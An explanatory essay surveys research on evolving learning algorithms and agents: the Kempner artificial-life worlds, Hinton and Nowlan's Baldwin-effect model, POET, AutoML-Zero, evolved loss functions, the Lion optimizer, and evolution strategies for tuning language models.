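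An agent needs water, energy and biomass, the material bodies are made of. Every action uses water and energy. The total biomass never changes, and an agent can reproduce only after collecting enough to make its child's body. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying stays in its cell. Agents can rest, turn left or right, step forward, eat each of the three resources, attack and reproduce. They all sense their own condition and the resources in their cell. Depending on the experiment, they may also have a compass and a view of the surrounding 7 by 7 cells.

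Each agent has a neural network with about 22,000 weights that chooses its actions. A child gets a copy of its parent's weights with a little random noise added. There is no reward and no target behavior.

The clearest result comes from a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other. In a typical run where agents had no compasses, they multiplied quickly in the water, but some wandered onto land, could not find their way back and died there. Each death moved biomass from the sea to the beach. After 125,000 steps nearly all of it was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000. A population with compasses began the same way, but around step 150,000 some agents started walking inland to eat the biomass and then returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps.

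Bejjani and colleagues call this behavior mining, and they counted it whenever the free biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times:

| World size | Starting agents | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
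| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Four runs is a small sample, but 192 more runs at two of the sizes showed the same pattern. Populations in the 128-cell world died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-cell world, and mining appeared about six times as fast in the larger world.

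To test whether a large world merely behaves like many small ones side by side, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds. Agents with compasses mined in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the 64 small ones, where many populations died out. A big population is less likely to die out from early bad luck, and it produces more mutations. A successful mutant also takes longer to spread across a big map, which leaves time for other strategies to develop.

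Increasing the resources helped, but starting with more agents did not, because populations in a world of a given size soon converged on the number its resources could support. In the 256-cell world, every population with the smallest networks and half of those with the largest died out, but in the 512-cell world both kinds mined and survived. A larger world therefore made the result less sensitive to the designers' choices. World size matters less to somebody who wants only one agent that can mine, because they could run many small worlds and take an agent from one that succeeded.

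Vision had a large effect in a second set of experiments, set in open ocean with attacks allowed. In the largest world, populations with vision averaged about 63,000 agents and blind ones about 23,000. In the 128-cell world, the figures were about 1,100 and 850. Agents that could see moved less and ate more, which is good evidence that they had evolved to look for food. A view of 3 by 3 cells was hardly better than blindness, and 9 by 9 was no better than 7 by 7.

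The evidence for hunting is weaker. In the 512-cell world, agents with vision attacked a third as often as blind ones and killed about twice as many per attack. But blind agents sometimes bunch together, so an attack in any direction hits another agent, and in the smallest of these worlds their attacks were at least as deadly as those of agents with vision.

### Did any of these agents learn?

The agents in the Kempner experiments did not learn during their lifetimes. Each agent's weights stayed the same from birth to death, and its network kept no state from one step to the next, so every improvement came from mutation and inheritance.

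The behavior that evolved may also be simpler than it looks. Agents with compasses mined in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. They mined in only three of four runs beside a channel and two of four around a lake, where no such rule works. Bejjani and colleagues suspect this explains the difference. If they are right, evolution found a good fixed rule for each map rather than a general ability to navigate.

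The search was also small. Running the networks of the biggest population for 1.7 million steps takes about 5×10¹⁵ operations, counting two for each weight. At the rate Cotra assumes for her worms, evolution would perform that many in half a billionth of a second. It would be unreasonable to expect so small a search to find a learning algorithm, even if the agents had been able to express one.

### When does learning pay?

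Evolution does not favor learning when a fixed behavior is enough, because a learner spends part of its life making mistakes. It can favor learning when the environment changes too quickly for inherited behavior to keep up.

Suppose an animal lives for 1,000 days and needs 100 of them to learn where to find food. Another animal inherits its parents' habit, which feeds it for all 1,000 days if the food is still in the same place and not at all if it has moved. If there is a 5% chance that the food moves between generations, the habit provides 950 days of food on average and learning provides 900. At 20%, the habit provides 800 and learning still provides 900. The two are equal at 10%, which is the share of its life that the learner spends learning. This comparison favors the habit, because it assumes that selection has always left the parents with the right one. Learning also fails if the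 food moves too often, such as every 50 days when the animal needs 100 days to find it.

Evolution can also respond to change without learning. In *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, selection favored variation among Avida programs in environments that changed in cycles. In one Kempner run, after agents had cleared a beach, biomass built up again at its ends and new groups evolved to mine it.

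Learning can be useful even when the environment never changes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that what animals learn can guide the evolution of their inherited traits, even though they don't pass on what they have learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed how, using a model of a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways of setting them is useful. A network with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so without learning, selection can't favor partial solutions and evolution is reduced to random search.

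Hinton and Nowlan then gave each of the 20 genes three forms. A gene can switch its connection on, switch it off, or leave it to learning. The organism learns by trying random settings for the connections left open, and it keeps the right combination if it ever finds it. Suppose that it makes 1,000 guesses in its life and that none of its fixed genes is wrong:

| Correct fixed genes | Left to learning | Chance per guess | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses |
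|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 0 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

Every additional correct gene now improves the organism's chances, so the isolated peak has become a slope. Organisms on that slope are fairly common. If half of all genes start out open, a quarter correct and a quarter wrong, about one organism in 315 has no wrong gene. With no open genes, only about one in a million would get all 20 right by luck. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the learning population found the solution after far fewer than a million organisms. Without learning, evolution never solved the problem. Even if an organism got all 20 genes right by luck, its offspring would usually have lost the combination because its mate lacked it.

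The last few genes tended to stay open, because an organism with only two or three settings to guess finds them almost immediately and gains little from inheriting them. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, dispute that the simulation showed the Baldwin effect, since the effect requires learned behavior to become genetically fixed. They read it as showing that evolution readily selects for the ability to learn, which is the more useful result for a search for learning algorithms.

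Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, and they say the effect matters little if evolution can already improve fitness gradually. They also supplied the learning procedure and the organism's ability to recognize success. Evolution determined only how much was left to learning. The AutoML-Zero search went further and evolved the rule that changes the connection strengths, but only when the correct strengths differed from task to task. A simulated world meant to produce learners therefore has to continually contain problems whose answers cannot be inherited.

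### Worlds that evolve with their inhabitants

One way to keep the problems coming is to let them evolve too. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A few numbers describe each course, including the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

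1. It mutates courses whose walkers already do well, scoring at least 200 points. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it at the outset, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial, and it gives priority to unusual ones. When there are too many courses, the oldest drops out.
2. It trains each walker on its own course with evolution strategies, testing 512 variations of the walker's weights at a time.
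3. It regularly tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The third step was essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET moved a copy to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET tested this upright walker on the original flat course, it beat the croucher and replaced it. After further training it scored 349, while the croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues trained the croucher on flat ground for another 3,000 rounds, and it still did not learn to stand.

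They then tried to train new walkers directly on some hard courses that POET had invented and solved. Solving a course requires a score of 230, but on three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first difficult obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling over. Training walkers on a series of courses that grew steadily harder towards the target often worked for the easiest class of target but fell far short on the harder ones, although it used as much computation as POET had. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class.

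These comparisons somewhat favor POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. POET can't aim for a course that someone chooses in advance, and it might never reach that course. The result still shows that the same training method can succeed or fail on a task depending on what the learner did before, and that useful preparation can look unrelated to the task.

POET uses a fixed training procedure written by people, so it does not search for learning algorithms. It could, however, supply the varied tasks that such a search needs. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) suggest this use in *Enhanced POET* and see it as a possible step towards Jeff Clune's "AI-generating algorithms", which would start from simple beginnings and produce powerful AI on their own.

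Later projects have automated the invention of worlds in other ways. Bejjani and colleagues mention LLM-POET (2024), which uses a large language model to evolve the environments. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) automatically searches for rules that produce varied ecosystems in cellular automata, which are worlds where simple local rules determine how everything changes. The paper still describes most artificial evolutionary systems as reaching a plateau in complexity.

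### Why do the systems stop inventing?

A common explanation is that evolution runs out of things to discover. Standish thinks evolution in Tierra and Avida quickly exhausts a fairly simple environment. POET provides a direct test of this idea. Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that it invented and solved. In the original version, the count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds because the obstacles were described by a handful of numbers, which limited their variety.

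In the 2020 version, a small evolving neural network generates the terrain, which can become as complex as the network does. A course now counts as new if it changes the ranking of the walkers, so nobody has to define in advance what makes a course interesting. This version kept producing new courses almost steadily for all 60,000 rounds, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores. It slowed a little after 30,000 rounds because harder courses took longer to solve. More computation would help with this slowdown, but it could not have kept the original version producing new courses. Wang and colleagues say even the improved version should stop eventually, because this walker can physically cross only a limited range of obstacle courses.

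The limit might instead come from the rules that the designers fix at the start. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* attributes part of Tierra's stagnation to small, uniform environments, and part to the lack of any selection among its basic "chemical" processes. In nature, life could build on whichever chemistry worked best. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, notes that Tierra and Avida protect their programs from being overwritten by others. The programs therefore never have to maintain or repair themselves, as living things do, although Taylor considers it an open question how much this matters.

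A third possibility is that the runs were too short. Standish admits that his run was not especially long, and that real complexity might build up slowly in the unused parts of a program. This is hard to rule out, because a run that has stalled looks the same as one that needs more time. The Kempner results give it only limited support. Bigger worlds made mining appear sooner and populations less likely to die out, but Bejjani and colleagues do not report a growing series of new abilities over the two million steps. The team is now spreading its simulations over several processors to make the worlds even larger. Aaron Walsman, who led the work, told John that nobody yet knows whether a virtual octopus would need an enormous world or just a small, well-designed one.

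Standish also doubts that Earth is a fair comparison. Because of the observation selection effect, people would see a history of increasing complexity even if nearly all evolving systems stall. In that case, Tierra's plateau is the normal outcome. He suggests running a great many different worlds and having a program recognize the few in which complexity increases, since no person could watch them all.

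## Can evolution build a learning algorithm out of basic operations?

The Kempner agents did not learn, and POET's walkers used a training procedure that people had written. A more direct approach is to treat the learning algorithm as code, mutate it and keep the versions that learn best. Three Google projects did this between 2020 and 2023. AutoML-Zero searched for a whole learner built from the operations of school mathematics, while the two later projects started with a working learner and searched for one part of it.

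### How AutoML-Zero runs a program

Every AutoML-Zero program has three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn, which share a small memory that holds single numbers, vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). Setup runs once and fills the memory. For each training example, Predict computes an answer, then Learn receives the correct answer and can change the memory. During testing, only Predict runs, using the memory as it was at the end of training. A program's fitness is its median accuracy over several tasks.

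The framework sets aside no memory for weights. A program can learn only if Learn writes a number that Predict later reads.

Real and colleagues provided 65 operations, chosen by following a typical school curriculum and stopping just before calculus. The list includes addition, sines, logarithms, matrix multiplication, averages and random numbers, but no derivatives. A program that uses gradient descent therefore has to compute the slope of the error from simpler operations.

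The main tasks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each task was to tell two classes apart. Real and colleagues used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and the other nine to choose among the finished programs. To save time, they compressed each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Half the computers worked on handwritten digits instead, because the added variety improved the results.

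The search ran as 10,000 processes, each with its own population of programs, and the processes occasionally exchanged programs. Before scoring a program, the computer trained it for ten steps. If its predictions then matched those of an earlier program, the computer reused the earlier score. It also stopped training programs that did badly early on. A single experiment evaluated a trillion programs, according to *automl zero humies competition entry*, which Real, Liang and colleagues submitted to a contest for evolved results that rival human work.

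### From empty programs to gradient descent

The first useful programs were linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Real and colleagues report that the weights were at first constants in the code, so these programs did not learn. Gradient descent came next, in a flawed form that later mutations corrected. A chart by Real and colleagues shows that evolution then produced the ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), gradients scaled to a standard length, and programs that multiply inputs by one another.

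One intermediate program learns with only seven instructions. Its Setup function gives the weights small random values and stores the constant −1.3. Predict multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products, and the evaluator converts the total to a probability. Learn divides that probability by −1.3 and adds the correct label, which is 0 or 1. It then multiplies each input by the result and adds the product to that input's weight.

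Suppose the inputs are 2 and −1, the label is 1, and both weights start at about zero. The predicted probability is 0.5, so Learn computes 1 − 0.5/1.3, or about 0.62. It adds 0.62 times the inputs to the weights, which become 1.23 and −0.62. The program now predicts 0.96 on the same example. This is gradient descent with a slightly wrong error term, since the correct one is the label minus the probability. Because Learn divides the probability by 1.3, the weights would keep changing even if the program already predicted 1.

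The best program used four techniques that researchers already knew:

- It adds random noise to the inputs.
- It multiplies inputs together in pairs, so that combinations of features count.
- It scales every gradient to the same length.
- It makes its final predictions with the sum of the weights from every step of training, which reduces the influence of the last few examples.

Removing the summed weights lowered accuracy by 4.11%, the largest loss of the four. The program switches to these weights for the test. Predict ends by copying them over the current weights, but Learn begins by restoring the current weights, so the copy has no effect during training. Learn never runs during the test, so the summed weights stay in place.

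### Comparison with hand-designed learners

Real and colleagues ran the image experiment 20 times. On pairs of classes that the search had not used, the evolved program beat a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent in 13 of the 20 runs. They then tested the best program on full-size images, after tuning its constants. For a fair comparison, they tuned two hand-designed learners with as much computation as they had spent on discovering and tuning the evolved one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two-class tasks from four image collections:

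| Image collection | Evolved program | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06 | 77.65 | 82.22 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12 | 59.58 | 85.14 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78 | 76.44 | 78.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.60 | 97.90 | 98.21 |

The evolved program beat both hand-designed learners on all four, including three that played no part in the search. It beat the two-layer network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. However, both hand-designed learners were very simple by the standards of 2020. The search space could not express convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image, or several other techniques that leading systems used. Real and colleagues called the work preliminary and wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms".

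Evolved programs also needed human help to work on tasks other than those they evolved on. Some used the length of a vector as their step size because it happened to have a suitable value on small images. On larger images the value was wrong, and accuracy could drop sharply. Real and colleagues had to read the code to find such lines and replace them with constants they could tune.

In further experiments, Real and colleagues started from a working neural network and changed the tasks. When programs had only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way to add noise inside the network, which makes the examples harder to memorize. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did. When the task was to distinguish all ten classes, 24 of 30 runs evolved programs that computed the step size from the average of the weights, compared with none of the 30 runs with two classes. They do not know why this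 helps.

### How much better than guessing?

The earlier figures of one acceptable program in 10 million or in 10¹² come from random search, which writes each program from scratch. Real and colleagues compared it with evolution on four versions of the problem of fitting a straight-line relationship:

| Programs per random success | Evolution's success rate, relative to random search |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2.9 times |
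| 10⁷ | 5.6 times |
| 10⁹ | 150 times |
| 10¹² | 23,000 times |

On the hardest version, evolution succeeded about once in 43 million programs. Its advantage over random search grew with difficulty because it could keep and improve a partly working program, while random search had to get every instruction right at once.

More computation helped too. In a simplified search space, Real and colleagues counted how often a run produced something better than a plain neural network. With 10 processes, none of 100 runs did. With 100 processes, 10% of runs did, and with 1,000 processes, 53% of 30 runs did. These runs all used the full set of improvements to the search, such as exchanging programs and skipping duplicates. With the basic evolutionary method, no run succeeded at any of the three scales.

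AutoML-Zero's best-known result, the two-layer network trained by backpropagation, came from a separate experiment with much more human guidance. Its tasks were based on the outputs of such networks. Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, and they fixed the length of each function to suit the known solution. Evolution still had to arrange the operations correctly. Learn had nine instructions and eight operations to choose from, and Predict had three of each. That leaves about 3.6 billion possible sequences of operations for the two functions, before counting which memory addresses each instruction uses.

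The evolved code also differs slightly from textbook backpropagation, which updates a weight in the second layer by multiplying the error by the strength of the signal that passed through that weight. The evolved code checks only whether there was a signal, not how strong it was.

### Evolving a loss function

Co-Reyes and Miao ran a narrower search, in which only the loss function could evolve. Their agents were neural networks that learned by gradient descent. Most of their experiments started from DQN, a 2013 algorithm that learned to play Atari video games.

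A DQN agent estimates a number Q for each action it could take, which is the total reward it expects to collect from then on. It can't check this estimate directly until the game is over. Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by learning a prediction from a later prediction. After one action, the agent has received a reward r and can estimate how good its new situation is. Together these give a target:

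Y = r + γ × (the highest Q in the new situation)

The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The error is δ = Q − Y, and DQN minimizes δ². Suppose the estimate Q was 10, the agent received a reward of 1, and the current estimate for its best next action is 8. With γ = 0.9, the target Y is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The old estimate was 1.8 too high, so training lowers it.

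Co-Reyes and Miao represented each loss function as a graph with up to 20 operations. The graph takes inputs such as the reward and the discount, and its last operation outputs the error. A mutation replaces one operation with another chosen at random. The graph can include whole neural networks, so evolution did not have to build them.

Each candidate first had to train an agent on CartPole, an easy task in which a moving cart balances a pole. A bad algorithm lets the pole fall almost immediately, so the test takes little compute. Only candidates that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 went on to full training. About 70% of proposed candidates duplicated an earlier one, and roughly 40% of the rest failed the CartPole test, which left about 18 in every 100 for full training. A search used 300 processors for three days and evaluated about 20,000 candidates.

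One set of searches began with random graphs. Evolution rediscovered DQN's temporal-difference loss exactly when these searches used both CartPole and a moon-landing game, but found the same formula without the discount when they used CartPole alone. Both versions got the highest possible score on their training tasks, so the missing discount could not be detected from the CartPole score.

The new algorithms came from searches that started with DQN, which ended with training scores 40% higher than searches from random graphs. The simpler of the two, DQNReg, minimizes

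δ² + 0.1 × Q

The extra term penalizes high estimates. For a fixed target Y, the loss is smallest when Q is 0.05 below Y, so training always pushes Q slightly below its target. Because each target depends on a later estimate, these small shortfalls add up, which fits the finding that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values. DQN tends to overestimate instead, because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates, and that one is often too high by chance. Underestimating does little harm as long as the best action still has the highest estimate.

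The second algorithm, DQNClipped, has a more complicated formula. It mostly behaves like ordinary temporal-difference learning, but lowers some overestimated values more strongly early in training. It outperformed both DQN and Double DQN, a human-designed correction for overestimation.

DQNReg did especially well in small grid worlds where the agent has to find keys and open doors. It solved some test worlds in which the older algorithms never earned any reward. Co-Reyes and Miao also tried it on four Atari games, although the search had never used a task with images:

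| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,390.4 | 2,097.5 | 734.7 | 1,364.5 |
| Bowling | 80.5 | 40.1 | 68.1 | 50.4 |
| Boxing | 100.0 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 88.0 |
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |

PPO is another widely used RL algorithm. DQNReg scored highest in all four games, but that is a small sample, and the other algorithms' scores come from earlier papers rather than from runs under identical conditions. The grid-world comparisons are more reliable because they used ten training runs for each algorithm.

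### Lion

An optimizer is the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice for large networks, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for a better optimizer by starting with a population of AdamW copies and mutating their code. They called the result Lion.

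Each search used 100 of Google's TPU chips for three days. It generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 needed evaluation because the rest duplicated earlier ones. Five searches and another round starting from the best program so far used about 3,000 chip-days in total. Evolution clearly beat both random search and tuning of AdamW's constants, even though each used four times as much computation. In a separate test, the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

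The training tasks took under 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. In many searches, programs kept improving on the small tasks after they had started to get worse on one about 500 times larger. This happened early in half of 50 searches. Without the larger tests, the highest-scoring program would often have been useless at full size.

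The winning program was messy. It took the arcsine of the gradient for no clear reason, and it computed a hyperbolic cosine that the next step overwrote. Its central operation divided a number by the square root of its own square, which leaves only the sign, +1 or −1. Another line updated the running average with the odd coefficient 1.109. Substituting one line into the other shows that this keeps 99.7% of the old average and adds 0.3% of the new gradient. Chen and colleagues simplified the program to three lines, where g is the gradient of a weight w, m is the running average and η is the step size:

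c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

The term λw gradually shrinks the weights, as in AdamW. Apart from that, every weight moves by exactly η at each step. If m is 0.5 and g is −2, then c is 0.25 and the weight goes down by η, just as it would if c were 0.001. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of two, which saves memory.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2% and reduced the computation for training an image generator by a factor of up to 2.3. It did as well as AdamW or better on language models. But the difference was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets, and its advantage shrank when each step used fewer than 64 examples. Google also used Lion in its search advertising system, which suggests it is useful outside benchmarks.

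Those results come from the team that discovered the rule. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) also rates Lion as equal or superior to the Adam family on several large tasks. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) is more cautious, and says that optimizers discovered on small models need especially careful testing across model sizes before they can be trusted with large language models.

### How much did evolution contribute?

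Gwern Branwen cites AutoML-Zero and the rediscovery of temporal-difference learning as cases of evolution inventing learning rules. He offered them as counterexamples to Steven Byrnes's claim that people, not automated search, directly invented every well-known learning algorithm.

Byrnes replied that the loss function in Co-Reyes and Miao's experiments contains at most 104 bits. He guessed that using it requires someone to first write thousands of lines of code to store the agent's experience, choose its actions and train its network. He was also unimpressed that the search had found temporal-difference learning, because the researchers had made sure that the search space included it. Co-Reyes and Miao say that their search language "should be expressive enough to represent existing algorithms".

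A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so 104 bits can pick out one item from 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2×10³¹. That is 13 bytes, enough for 13 letters of plain text. By that measure, evolution supplied very little of the finished learner.

The search evaluated only about 20,000 candidates, or one for every 10²⁷ in a space of that size. Evaluating the whole space at the same speed would take about 8×10²⁴ years.

That does not make evolution 10²⁷ times better than random search, because many graphs compute the same formula and many different formulas might work well, so random search might succeed long before it had tried every graph. DQNReg is also close to DQN, where its search began. It can be written as DQN plus two operations, one that multiplies Q by a tenth and one that adds the result, and the search language already included multiplication by a tenth. The direct comparisons in AutoML-Zero, where evolution's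 advantage reached a factor of 23,000, are better evidence of what selection adds.

The 104-bit figure is rough, and Byrnes was not certain of it. Choosing one of 26 operations for each of 20 positions takes 94 bits before counting the connections between them, so the maximum may be higher. His argument does not depend on the exact number, because even several hundred bits would be tiny compared with the surrounding code.

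But AutoML-Zero's best program is a complete learner, with its own model and its own way of computing gradients, and it has only 16 instructions after simplification. Choosing their operations takes about 90 bits, not counting memory addresses and constants. People supplied the operations and the loop that runs the program's three functions, but no neural network or training rule. Byrnes's objection is therefore much weaker against this experiment than against Co-Reyes and Miao's. It is stronger against the two-layer network, since the researchers chose that search space to fit the answer.

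Byrnes thinks such searches may well help to produce general intelligence. But he doubts that they can supply enough information to build a learner whose basic workings nobody understands, which is part of his wider case against the evolution analogy. The three projects mostly support this doubt. People could explain DQNReg and Lion in a few lines, and they worked out the best AutoML-Zero program after some effort. The unexplained step-size rule for ten classes is a small exception.

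Real and colleagues expected faster hardware and more efficient search methods to make broader search spaces practical. In their 2026 search for RL algorithms, Li and colleagues instead used a language model to write the variations.

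## When does evolution find better learning rules than gradient descent?

AutoML-Zero and the two projects after it searched over code, where even the smallest change alters a whole instruction. A learning rule can also be a neural network that takes in quantities such as gradients or rewards and computes how to change the learner's weights. Small changes to this network's own weights usually change its behavior only slightly, so the outer loop can look for the slope of the score, meaning how much the score would rise or fall as those weights change. Evolution strategies estimate the slope by trial and error, while meta-gradient methods calculate it.

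Calculating a gradient usually takes far less compute than evolutionary search, because one pass gives the gradient for every weight. But a learning rule can be scored only after a learner has trained with it, often for thousands of updates, and calculating a gradient through that many updates can fail badly.

### How evolution strategies estimate a slope

Suppose that the rule has d weights, written together as θ. The computer makes n altered copies of the rule, trains a learner with each copy and combines the scores:

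estimated slope = (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σε) ε

Each trial uses a new ε, a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets the size of the changes, F(θ + σε) is the score of the altered rule, and Σ adds up the results of the n trials. Multiplying each change by its score gives more influence to the changes that scored well. The outer loop then moves θ a short way in the estimated direction and repeats the process.

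For example, if a rule has a single weight, θ = 2, and a score of 3θ, the true slope is 3. With σ = 0.1, the changes ε = 1 and ε = −1 score 6.3 and 5.7, and the formula gives (6.3 − 5.7)/(2 × 0.1) = 3. The trial with ε = 1 would give 63 on its own, because the formula uses the whole score and not just the improvement. Subtracting a baseline, here the unaltered rule's score of 6, gives (6.3 − 6)/0.1 = 3.

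With many weights, every trial changes all of them at once, and a single score cannot separate their effects. If the score is linear (a weighted sum of the rule's weights) and its true slope is g, one trial with the baseline subtracted contributes ε(ε·g). This equals g on average, but its average squared length is d + 2 times that of g. The squared error of one trial is therefore d + 1 times the squared slope, and averaging n trials divides it by n:

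expected squared error = ((d + 1)/n) × |g|²

Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove this for a layer of a neural network in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, using pairs of trials that make the same change in opposite directions. They also show that a baseline that takes less compute, the average score of the other trials, roughly halves the squared error for the same number of trials.

A rule with 100 weights therefore needs about 100 trials before the error is as small as the slope, and a rule with a million weights needs about a million. Li and colleagues estimated that fully evaluating an RL algorithm takes nearly six GPU-hours. At that rate, the million trials needed for one step of the outer loop would take almost six million GPU-hours.

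### Why 30 trials can be enough

Calculations like this made evolution strategies look hopeless for large networks. Earlier projects had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of 30 to tune every weight of language models with up to eight billion weights.

Their main test was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared evolution strategies with PPO and with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores several answers to the same question against one another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models, with GRPO comparing 30 answers at a time:

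| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout, which makes the result more impressive. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports that evolution strategies performed about as well as GRPO at fine-tuning Qwen models.

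For a linear score, the error formula correctly predicts that 30 trials on seven billion weights will give an error about 15,000 times as long as the slope. But the formula counts errors in every direction equally, and almost all of this error is at right angles to the slope, where it doesn't affect a linear score. Movement along the slope is right on average, and with 30 trials it is typically off by about a quarter, however many weights there are.

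Sideways movement does harm where the score curves, because a long step can end somewhere worse. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) uses this to explain the small populations. In tests on a language model learning Sudoku and on a small image classifier, the improvement per step rose with population size and then leveled off. Once the population was large enough to avoid the harm from curvature, extra trials made the steps shorter but no more useful. Qiu and colleagues guess that their result may be related to earlier evidence that tuning a language model involves relatively few independent directions. The two explanations are compatible, because sideways movement does little harm when the score is nearly flat in most directions.

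But a direction that doesn't affect the trained task may affect other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies were competitive with GRPO, but that the model got steadily worse at an earlier skill while it trained on Countdown. Its weights moved about 1,000 times as far as they did under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had found less disruption from evolution strategies when they trained a model to give shorter answers. They measured disruption by how far its answers had moved from the original model's on new prompts for the same task, so they could have missed damage to unrelated skills.

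The number 30 isn't special either. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trace many failures of small populations to how researchers process the scores. When answers are marked only right or wrong, two altered models often get the same total, so comparing them doesn't show which way to change the weights. Researchers also commonly rescale the scores in each round to a standard spread. With a population of two, models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights improved on two tasks without this rescaling but got worse or collapsed with it.

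### Training from scratch

All these models had already learned a great deal by gradient descent. When Sarkar and colleagues instead tried evolution strategies on an untrained language model, population size made a large difference.

Sarkar and colleagues first had to reduce the computation needed for large populations. Changing a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at random normally takes almost 17 million random numbers per trial. Their method, EGGROLL, draws two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other to get a change for each weight, so it needs only 8,192. Each change is more restricted, but adding many of them together removes that restriction from the combined update. They report a hundredfold increase in training speed for billion-parameter models with large populations. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut adds less than 0.1%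 to the squared error for a layer of this size.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a network that used only 8-bit whole numbers, which makes ordinary gradient descent awkward. A population of two did much worse than larger ones. With 1,048,576 trials per step, the network reached an error of 3.40 bits per character of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size, but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The result shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch if computation is plentiful. It doesn't establish that they are the better training method, because the two networks had different designs.

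Sarkar and colleagues also worked out when the estimate approaches the true slope as networks grow. A random change to d weights has a length of about σ√d, so σ has to shrink faster than 1/√d to keep the trials close to the current network. If σ shrinks more slowly, the estimate can grow without limit even on a smooth score. If it shrinks fast enough, evolution strategies follow nearly the same path as gradient descent, but with more noise. So in a large network, their main advantage is that they work when nobody can calculate the gradient or when the calculated gradient is useless.

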